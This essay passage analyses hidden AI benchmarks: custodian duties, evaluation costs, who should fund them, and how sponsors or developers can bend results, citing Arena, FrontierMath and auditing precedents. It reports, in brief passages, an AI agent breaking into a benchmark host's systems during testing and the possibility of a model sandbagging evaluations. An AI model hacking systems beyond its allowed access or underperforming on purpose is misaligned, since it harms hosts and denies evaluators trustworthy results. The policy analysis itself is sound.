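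In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic, using an old public model, GPT-2, and a public biology dataset. The test itself took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). In a more demanding trial in 2026, described in *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate that no model had processed before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, encrypted the prompts and judged the responses.

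The trial still required trust in Google. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computer and ran the service that verified the chip's report. Some of the code for running Gemini was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Many of the authors work at Google. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would reduce the evaluator's dependence on Google, but Google would then have to trust that company and the chip's manufacturer with its weights.

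| Method | What it protects | What people still have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The questions, if the developer keeps its promise | The developer's honesty and record-keeping | Legal work, and no score for a model whose maker refuses the terms |
| Neutral hardware | The questions, even from a dishonest developer | The operator, which holds a copy of the model | Computing, and the exclusion of most large closed models |
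| Secure enclave | The questions and the model | The chip maker, the cloud company and any code nobody has checked | Legal agreements and code review |

Trask and colleagues estimate that an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing required, based on figures from the chip maker Nvidia. Legal and engineering work accounted for more of the effort. The trial used a single graphics processor, so the overhead would rise for the largest models, which need many machines linked together.

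An agent that searches the web can leak test questions, and none of these methods prevents that. If it types a GAIA question into a search engine, the search company receives the question. ARC Prize turns web search off for this reason, but a benchmark of web research can't, so it has to replace its questions more often or use a saved copy of part of the web.

### What a custodian should have to do

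Any company, university, government institute or clearing house that holds a hidden test should have the same basic duties. The custodian should record every person and machine that opens the questions, and keep that record where those people can't edit it. For each test run, *GUIGuard-Bench* proposes also recording the model's name and version, the time, the benchmark version and the number of retries. A custodian could publish much of this without revealing any questions. If answers later appeared online, the record would narrow the search for the source.

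Outsiders should audit the questions while the test is still in use. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics, but they review its methods and policies, not every result. Auditors could read a random sample on the custodian's machines, which would avoid creating more copies. If 20 of 400 questions were faulty, a sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one, though the auditors would still have to recognise the fault. The auditors should have no ties to the developers and should rotate, as Wohnig and colleagues suggest for their exam board. When auditors find a mistake, the custodian should disclose it, fix it and score every model again, following Cruz and Aji's rule for faulty scoring.

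A custodian has a reason to keep quiet about a leak, since the news can make its test worthless. The rules should therefore set a deadline for disclosure before any leak happens. The notice should describe what leaked and when, and identify the scores that may be affected. It should also name the benchmark, which OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in did not do. The custodian may need to delay publishing details that would help others find a copy, but it can announce immediately that the scores are in doubt.

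Finally, the custodian should announce a rule for retiring the test before the first model is tested. The rule could set a retirement date and a maximum number of scores, and require earlier retirement after a confirmed leak. When a new version replaces the old one, running several models on both would show how much harder or easier the new version is. The custodian should then publish the old questions, answers and scoring records, except where the questions are dangerous, so that anyone can check scores they previously had to take on trust.

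## What would it cost, and should AI developers pay?

A custodian that logs every access, pays auditors and replaces its questions on schedule needs a steady income, and so does anyone who runs the tests. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an EvalEval Coalition article on Hugging Face, the Princeton team spent about $40,000 on its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which involved 21,730 runs of one agent attempting one task. A single evaluation on PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Researchers can shorten older tests to cut their cost by a factor of 100 to 200, but for agent tests the factor is only 2 to 3.5.

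### Why agent tests cost more and shorten less

In an ordinary test, a model reads a question and gives a short answer. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a test of 1,000 questions, with about 100 tokens in each question and 20 in each answer. The test costs $1.60 with an expensive model and a second model to mark the answers.

An agent may take dozens of steps, and it usually has to reread its earlier work at each one. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents often use hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) counted 242 full benchmark runs by agents, which cost about $46,000 in total, or about $190 each.

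The price depends heavily on the model and its scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another completed 42% for $171. Some recent tests have been cheaper. The 156 runs in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cost about $115, or 74 cents each, compared with $1.84 per run in the Princeton project, though the tasks were different. Six agents tied near the top of that benchmark's leaderboard still differed 7.3-fold in typical token use.

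Ordinary tests are easy to shorten because they have thousands of questions, many of which distinguish between the same models. One method cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores with an error of about 2%. GAIA has only 165 public questions, so a proportional cut would leave about one.

Ndzomga's method for agent tests keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve it. That product is 0.25 when half of the agents succeed but only about 0.05 when 95% do. Dropping the easiest and hardest tasks shortened the benchmarks by 44% to 70%, or by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, which is slightly less than the coalition's figures.

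Even in the least favourable check, the best short tests put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but they were much worse at predicting the scores themselves. A short test may therefore be good enough for a leaderboard but not for a regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The method also needs earlier agents' results, so somebody must first pay to run the full version of any new benchmark. For tests in which agents train models, nobody has found a general way to save money without measuring less.

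Repeating tests adds to the cost of evaluation. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. A company that wants a dependable agent cares more about the second figure, which costs eight times as much to measure.

### A yearly budget for one set of tests

Suppose one organisation maintains a set of agent tests like Princeton's, keeps part of it hidden and tests nine models every three months. Running the tests once on all nine models costs $40,000, so running them eight times costs $320,000. Doing that every three months costs $1.28 million a year.

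Security staff would cost more than the runs. Someone has to be available to answer alarms all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. IFP put the cost of each CAISI employee at $350,000 a year, or about $1,400 per working day. Auditors and question writers would cost roughly the same, though specialist firms may charge more.

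Hard security questions are the most expensive per question. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, someone asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Such a question may also not stay hard for long, because a responsible buyer would report the flaw to the software's maker, and agents can look it up once the maker publishes a fix.

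The table combines these prices with Hugging Face's advertised storage price and the coalition's estimate of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a chip for running large models. All the quantities are assumptions.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | $40,000 per pass, eight repeats, four rounds | $1,280,000 |
| Security staff | Five people at $350,000 | $1,750,000 |
| Security audits | Four, each taking one specialist three months at the same rate | $350,000 |
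| Hosting | Ten terabytes at $12 each per month, and eight H100s rented all year | $177,000 |
| New ordinary questions | 400, each taking an expert one day at $1,400 | $560,000 |
| New security questions | Ten unpublished flaws at $75,000 | $750,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $4.87 million** |

The total is less than half of what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. It is close to the $5 million cost of protection in the 20-laboratory example only by coincidence.

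A more ambitious programme could cost several times as much. A test with ten security flaws is coarse, because each flaw is worth 10 percentage points of the score. Using a hundred flaws would cost $7.5 million, more than everything else in the table combined. Adding PaperBench for the same nine models, with the same repeats and rounds, would cost about $2.7 million.

### What reusing results could save

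For the organisation in the example, reusing results would reduce only the cost of running the tests. If half of the runs it needed already existed in a usable form, it would save $640,000, or 13% of its budget.

The field as a whole could save much more. The coalition describes a laboratory, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to test many of the same models on the same benchmarks. If all four ran the full programme in the table, they would spend a total of $5.12 million on runs. Sharing one set of results would save them $3.84 million, which is more than the $3.59 million budgeted for everything else.

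The EveryEvalEver database makes this easier by converting results from different harnesses into a single format. A record can include every question, response and mark, so a researcher can look for errors or try a new way of scoring without paying for new runs. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the database's roughly 230,000 results would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on model prices. They consider the low figure unrealistic, and neither figure includes the extra cost of agents or repeated runs. Even the high estimate is only slightly more than the $320,000 for one repeated round of agent tests, so the biggest savings would come from sharing agents' results.

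The database has few of those results so far. Princeton's agent-testing team accounts for just 342 records. Many records also lack details that matter for reuse, and 98% don't identify the service that ran the model. Two groups could split the cost of eight repeats by running four each, but only if they knew they had used the same settings.

Hidden tests would benefit least from reuse, because publishing the questions and answers would spoil them. Their custodians could still share scores, costs and settings, so that others would at least know which runs they didn't need to pay for. Reusing a result also can't replace an independent check when the only existing result comes from the model's developer.

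### Why developers might owe the money

Even with a good deal of reuse, somebody has to pay several million dollars a year. One argument for charging AI developers starts from the break-in at Hugging Face and has three premises:

1. Developers' agents create risks for hosts and custodians, who bear much of the damage.
2. Developers can reduce those risks more cheaply than anyone else.
3. The party that can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay for it, because it will then have a reason to choose the cheapest protection.

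Lawyers call this party the "least-cost avoider".

The break-in is good evidence for the first premise. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue similarly in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that when developers release models that help people carry out cyberattacks, the costs fall mainly on the victims, so developers don't fully count them when deciding what to release. But human intruders and careless custodians can also leak a test, so developers' agents create only part of the risk.

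The second premise is plausible but harder to establish. A developer controls the environment where it tests its agents, while a host must defend against every developer's agents. Some security researchers blamed the July break-in on a badly configured test environment, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). If they are right, one company might have prevented it by correcting its own settings. But the extra computing for OpenAI's new controls could cost far more than better alarms at a host. The controls also protect many people besides hosts, so it would be unfair to count their whole cost as a cost of protecting benchmarks.

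Both sides also need to take precautions, because only the host can limit what an intruder can reach with a stolen password. If developers had to cover every loss, even when the host had been careless, the host would have less reason to spend on security.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't justify charging developers for the whole budget. The risk that an agent will break out has little to do with the cost of writing 400 questions or repeating a test eight times. Security staff and audits ($2.1 million) are most closely connected to break-ins, though some of that work would be necessary even without AI agents. A better reason to charge developers for the rest is that they use the scores to improve and sell their models.

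### A levy, a fee or liability

New York will soon have a levy, a compulsory charge on a whole industry, for AI oversight. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to pay proportionate shares of the cost of a new state oversight office, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the office had opened registration by November. The money will fund the office, not test servers, but the law shows that a legislature can charge AI developers for oversight.

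New York's RAISE Act counts a developer as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A levy with the same thresholds could fund the budget above at a very low rate. If ten developers qualified and each had only the minimum revenue, a 0.1% levy on revenue would raise $5 million.

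Revenue is fairly easy to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities, but it is a poor measure of risk. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, while a young company could build a dangerous model before it has many customers. The computing power used in training is probably a better measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can train the largest models, and that each does so only once or twice a year. But a charge on training would miss the computing power developers use for testing, and the July break-in happened during testing. A developer could also avoid the charge by keeping its model just below the threshold at which it applies.

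With either measure, a careless developer pays as much as a careful one. A discount for developers whose test environments pass an inspection would give them some reason to isolate their agents better. Faivre and Cen also warn that the money may never reach the people who oversee AI unless the law reserves it for them.

A fee per evaluation would charge developers according to how much testing they use. In the example, the organisation tests nine models in each of four rounds, so it would have to charge about $135,000 for each of the 36 evaluations to cover its full budget. But most of its costs stay the same however many models it tests. If developers submitted half as many, it would have to raise the fee to about $235,000, which might drive more of them away. The fee would also give developers a reason to test less, so it works best when the law or big customers require the tests.

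Liability would make developers pay for damage their agents cause. Under a recent California law, defendants can't escape liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in September and argues that the company should not be able to push the costs of its decisions onto others, Lotz reports. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST is asking for a court order against further unauthorised access, which could prevent another break-in but wouldn't fund any shared tools.

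But a host can claim compensation only if it can identify the developer, which Hugging Face couldn't do until OpenAI came forward. If half of all break-ins are never traced, developers can expect to pay for only half the damage. A large potential bill could also discourage developers from looking closely at their logs, so liability needs to come with a duty to report break-ins and a heavier penalty for hiding them.

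The loss can be hard to prove too. Researchers who publish a free benchmark lose no revenue when its answers leak, although they may have to spend months replacing it. Fines under New York's law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but they wouldn't help these researchers, because the law gives private parties no right to sue.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes applying the liability rules for nuclear power to AI catastrophes. A developer would have to carry insurance and pay for damage up to a limit, even if it had not been careless. A break-in at a test host is a much smaller event, but under a similar rule the host would not have to prove what went wrong inside the developer's systems. The developer could still object if the host had failed to limit the damage, so the host would keep a reason to act quickly.

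| Instrument | Does it fund prevention? | Does it compensate for damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on revenue or computing power | Yes, before any harm occurs | Only if the law sets money aside for victims |
| Fee per evaluation | Yes, but income falls when developers test less | No |
| Liability for damage | Not directly, though the threat of a claim may lead developers to contain their agents better | Yes, if the victim can identify the developer and prove a loss |

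Liability is a poor way to protect a hidden test because compensation comes only after the harm and cannot make the test secret again. A small levy to fund security staff, audits and new questions would protect hidden tests better, while liability would give each developer a reason to control its own agents. Developers that wanted additional tests could pay the cost of running them, about $36,000 for one model in one round.

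### What happened when drug companies paid their regulator

Drug companies have helped pay for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Before then, taxpayers covered the whole cost. The fee for a new application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* reports that fees provided over 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs by fiscal 2025.

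The fees appear to have achieved their main purpose of speeding up reviews. The median time to approve a new drug fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the act. The share of reviewed drugs that the FDA approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. This increase is weak evidence that the fees made the FDA more willing to approve drugs, because companies may have submitted better applications or the FDA's standards may have changed for other reasons.

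A study by Carpenter and colleagues is more worrying. The research review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* reports its finding that, after the act took effect, approvals clustered just before the FDA's deadlines and were associated with more safety problems once the drugs were on sale. This suggests that the deadlines put pressure on the FDA, not that companies bought particular decisions. But the companies do help to shape the conditions under which the FDA works. The act needs renewing every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate behind closed doors over how the fees will be used. Since 2003, the FDA has also held separate meetings with patients and other members of the public.

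An AI levy could avoid this problem if the law set the rate and testers set their own timetable, without regular negotiations with the companies that pay. The timetable matters because testers already have too little time, and some told Axios that they get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers also depend on developers for access, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said they therefore had to stay on the developers' "good side". A levy would make testers less dependent on developers for money, but a law would also have to guarantee them access.

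A levy could also lead Congress to spend less on CAISI. According to the review for emergency physicians, the FDA's fees gave Congress less reason to fund that agency. If legislators cut CAISI's budget by the amount the levy raised, developers would pay more without any increase in testing.

### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

New York's thresholds would spare small developers from a levy. They also create a cliff, since a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million owes a share. Charging only for revenue above $500 million would remove the cliff, though the rate would have to be higher. A fee per evaluation is harder on small developers. $135,000 is a negligible sum for OpenAI but could be a large part of a university team's budget, so the organisation might have to test such teams' models at a discount and recover the difference from others.

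Small developers also pose a problem for liability, since they may be unable to pay for the damage they cause. Compulsory insurance would help, and many developers may already have some cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far.

Foreign developers could avoid a levy on training by training their models elsewhere, and some domestic developers might do the same. A charge on sales within the country would be harder to avoid, because it would apply to companies regardless of where they were based. Some avoidance would be tolerable. If companies avoided the charge on half of the revenue in the earlier example, the government could still raise $5 million by increasing the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

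Developers of open-weight models are harder to charge. They may earn little from a model that anyone can download for free, and they don't control the computers that other people run it on. Whoever sets up the test is then probably the least-cost avoider and should be liable if an agent breaks out. But they may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Suing them would then achieve little, so the host would have to rely on defences that somebody had paid for in advance.

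## Who could bend the results, and what would prevent it?

A company that pays for a test, hosts it or supplies the model can change the outcome without falsifying a score. Suppose model A solves 80% of programming questions and 60% of writing questions, and model B does the reverse. On a test with 70 programming questions and 30 writing questions, A wins 74 to 66. If the proportions are swapped, B wins by the same margin. Whoever sets the proportions can therefore decide which model wins, even though every answer is marked correctly.

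There are other ways to influence a result. A developer that sees the questions early can prepare for them. Whoever controls publication can leave out bad scores, and a developer can refuse to let a critical evaluator test its next model.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether Arena, the leaderboard based on visitors' votes and then called Chatbot Arena, favoured some companies. The study combined records of about 2 million head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and the study grew out of Cohere's complaint that one of its models appeared in too few comparisons.

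Developers could enter unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, see the scores and publish only the score of the version they released. The researchers examined a sample of battles from January to March 2025 and traced 27 such versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

Arena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π. The chance that model i beats model j is

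π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The method assumes that each published score comes from a fair sample of battles. A company that tests many versions and publishes the highest score breaks this assumption, because part of that score is luck. The same problem arises with repeated entries to any benchmark.

The two sides disagree about how much the luck raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the size of the gain depends on it. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%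 of battles, ignoring ties, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The operators replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. New votes should eventually remove the advantage, though perhaps after the launch publicity. One pair of copies is not enough to estimate the usual gain.

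Arena's operators also argued that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is useful. But the version Arena's voters like best may not be the one customers get. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to please voters.

Developers also get data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. To measure its value, they trained three copies of a small model on mixes containing different shares of Arena data. They then compared each copy with one of Meta's Llama models on 500 Arena-style questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The extra data didn't improve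 scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Arena's operators fairly pointed out that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge differs from Arena itself, but the experiment is still good evidence that the data helps a model answer the kind of question Arena's visitors ask.

One dispute was mostly about which models count as open. The operators said open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not the 8.8% they attributed to the researchers. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding models that have open weights but are otherwise closed brings the researchers' total to 38.6%.

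LMArena denied having a secret policy. It had published its testing rules in March 2024, and said that any developer could test as many versions as the system could handle. Willison was disappointed that its first responses didn't address the main complaint, that companies could hide their low scores.

Arena has since changed some of its rules, as it explains in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) and a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

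| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena publishes scores for public models and gives developers the private ones in confidence |
| Cap private versions, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Give more battles to models whose scores are least certain | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments |
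| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also marks a score as preliminary if it rests on votes cast before the model's release, and keeps that label until enough new votes arrive. This removes much of the luck from the final score, but the public still can't see how many versions a company tried.

### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

OpenAI had a more direct role in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, because it paid for them. The research group Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the sponsor. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI later reported that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%, when other leading models scored less than 2%. The public did not learn that OpenAI had funded the test until around then.

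Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had both the questions and the solutions for all but a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

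Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with the mathematicians.

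The 50 hidden problems meant to provide an independent check could not have confirmed o3's score at launch, because Epoch was still finalising them when it published its clarification. OpenAI was also due to receive the questions, though not the solutions, and could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

Fifty problems are also too few to detect a small advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points on the 50 problems and just under 3 on the other 250. The two scores would have to differ by more than about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

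None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The arrangement did give OpenAI material its rivals lacked, and it left outsiders unable to rule out an unfair advantage. Epoch had approached several other funders first, so without OpenAI's money there might have been no benchmark on this scale.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. The promise was immediately useful because OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems. But it did not commit Epoch to refusing sponsors who want to own the questions.

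### Evaluators who need to be invited back

An evaluator that owns its questions still needs access to the model it tests. Some testers get days instead of weeks to study the model. Axios reported in July 2026 that researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers. The connection's usage limits stopped them from running large tests.

A developer can make a tester's report much less informative without hiding anything, by allowing less time for testing. Suppose a tester can make 100 attempts a day to provoke a dangerous behaviour and never sees it. After 15 days, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 0.2% of attempts. After three days, the limit is 1%. If the tester also has to share those 100 daily attempts equally with two others, the limit rises to 3%.

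Testers also need information about the model. When METR tested o3, it warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing. METR also had limited information about the model, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define the term.

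Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on developers' good side, and he attributes the short windows and limited connections to voluntary access. Evaluators told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, that they had to be careful if they wanted companies to let them back in (Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026)). These accounts are good evidence of the pressure, but they don't show how often evaluators have softened a finding, because there is no record of what someone decided not to write.

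Testing without an invitation is a limited alternative. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that researchers need an account, which the company can restrict, and that many companies block certain requests. The security researcher Thorsten Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had attacked other organisations' systems, nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered or verified what had happened. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face detected its own break-in, though it did not identify which model was behind it.

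A government tester's superiors can stop it from publishing, as CAISI's reportedly did in June. They can hold back every report, while a developer can punish an evaluator only by withholding its own models, which leaves the evaluator free to report on everyone else's. But legislators can protest in public when the government holds back a report, as Senator Budd did, and few people would hear about an evaluator that a developer didn't invite back. CAISI is exposed to pressure from developers too. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* lists it with METR and Apollo Research among the testers that lack the time and access for rigorous work.

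### What financial auditing suggests

Companies have long chosen and paid the firms that check their accounts. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the US watchdog group POGO, argues that these auditors are not independent, because the companies that hire them can also fire them.

Companies have a reason to want honest auditors. *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle* (Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, 2019) points out that auditors help companies raise money by making their accounts more trustworthy. An AI developer with a safe model might likewise prefer a strict evaluator whom customers believe. But the developer benefits from that choice only if customers can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one.

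The accord that AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't say who qualifies or what independence requires, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise while undergoing very different checks. For example, an evaluator could agree to examine only a few safeguards, and customers might take its favourable report as approval of the whole system. The gap Desai describes is real, though her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

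Auditors often keep the same client for decades. Brookings' *An intermediate approach to the auditor rotation issue* reports that almost 36% of the companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, had used the same auditor for at least 21 years. The European Union proposed making companies change auditors every six or 12 years. The US Congress opposed making this compulsory, so Brookings' *Keeping corporate managements honest* suggested requiring companies to invite competing bids every 15 years. Rotation would have greater drawbacks in AI, where a new evaluator may need weeks to learn a system but get only days.

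Another reform left auditors with less non-audit business to lose by upsetting a client. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, audits made up only about half of the fees that US auditors charged the public companies they audited. By 2006 the share was about 80%, according to NASBA's *Co-Chairs Statement* (2011). The change matters for AI because evaluators such as Scale AI and Arena also sell other services to developers. But even an auditor that does no consulting depends on the client for the audit fee.

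Britain removed that dependence for some public bodies. Public Sector Audit Appointments, created in 2014, chooses auditors for about 500 of them under five-year contracts. Firms bid for a block of audits and the appointing body decides who audits whom, according to Board Agenda's *Audit woes and reform wrangles* (2018). The system cost £54.5 million a year, or about £109,000 per audited body. It shows that a third party can assign auditors on a large scale, but not that the audits were more accurate.

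Most of this evidence describes how closely auditors are tied to their clients but doesn't measure how often those ties changed an audit. The experiment with factory inspectors in Gujarat is stronger evidence that such ties can change an audit, because it compared inspectors' reports under the two systems.

### Which safeguard blocks which influence

Publishing the funding agreement prevents secret influence. The agreement should state who owns the questions, who sees them early and who can delay publication. FrontierMath's contributors needed to know these terms as well as OpenAI's name. Disclosure lets readers discount a suspicious score, but the sponsor still has the questions.

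Equal access prevents a head start, but letting everyone test without limit isn't enough, because a company with 27 versions ready gains more from unlimited testing than a university with one. A cap on testing would narrow the gap, as would giving every entrant the same data at the same time.

Registering a test before anyone knows the result prevents selective publication. The developer names the model and the test, and the host commits to publishing the score whatever it is. Arena already does this for public models, whose tests nobody can stop once they begin. Extending the rule to unreleased models might discourage developers from submitting early versions. The host could reduce this problem by publishing the scores of rejected versions only after the product is released, without describing those versions. Readers would at least learn that the chosen version was the best of 27 tested.

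Having a third party assign evaluators, as the proposed clearing house would, protects them from losing their next contract over a harsh report. But a developer could still give the assigned evaluator only three days and a congested connection, so the rules also need to guarantee a minimum amount of time and access. The Future of Life Institute supports giving the European Commission every level of access that a developer's employees have. Outside evaluators may need less, but with a legal minimum they wouldn't have to please the company to get adequate time and access.

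A duty to publish by a fixed date is the best protection against a superior or sponsor who wants to suppress the results. Each evaluation report should also explain its limits. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, recommends stating why the evaluators developed a test and in which contexts its results apply. That would make it harder for a developer to present a narrow check as general approval.

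If funding is committed for several years, a funder can't respond to a bad result by cutting the budget. This matters most for small evaluators, which Tech Policy Press describes as vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they assess. Multi-year funding doesn't help if the developer responds by withdrawing the model instead.

None of these safeguards determines who chooses the questions, and a test can cover subjects unevenly even when no one chooses them. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Changes to the scoring can also reorder a ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that many models moved when Arena redefined its measure of how reliably agents use a command line. A host should publish the mix of subjects and every change to the scoring, and let people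 with no model on the leaderboard review both.

Registration and published agreements are the easiest of these measures to adopt, and a host could start on both immediately. Guaranteed access and a duty for government testers to publish probably need legislation. The table shows where each of the four models is most vulnerable.

| Route of influence | Hosting company | Pooled fund | Government institute | Consortium or clearing house |
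|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | The host may favour tests that suit its customers | Donors may steer grants towards subjects they like | Ministers may direct testing at foreign rivals | Consortium members may vote for tests that suit their models |
| Seeing questions or data early | Customers may learn from private tests | Low risk if donors have no access to hidden tests | Low risk if developers never receive the questions | High risk if members write the questions; lower if a clearing house holds them |
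| Selecting results | The host may let customers hide low scores | Maintainers decide, but may fear losing their next grant | Superiors may halt publication | Members may vote to keep results private; a clearing house could have to publish them |
| Withdrawing access or money | A large customer may leave | Donors may stop giving | Legislators may cut the budget, and developers may withdraw their models | Members may leave, and developers may opt out of audits |
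| Most useful safeguard | Registration of every test | Multi-year pledges and published agreements | A duty to publish and a legal right of access | Outside question writers and random assignment of evaluators |
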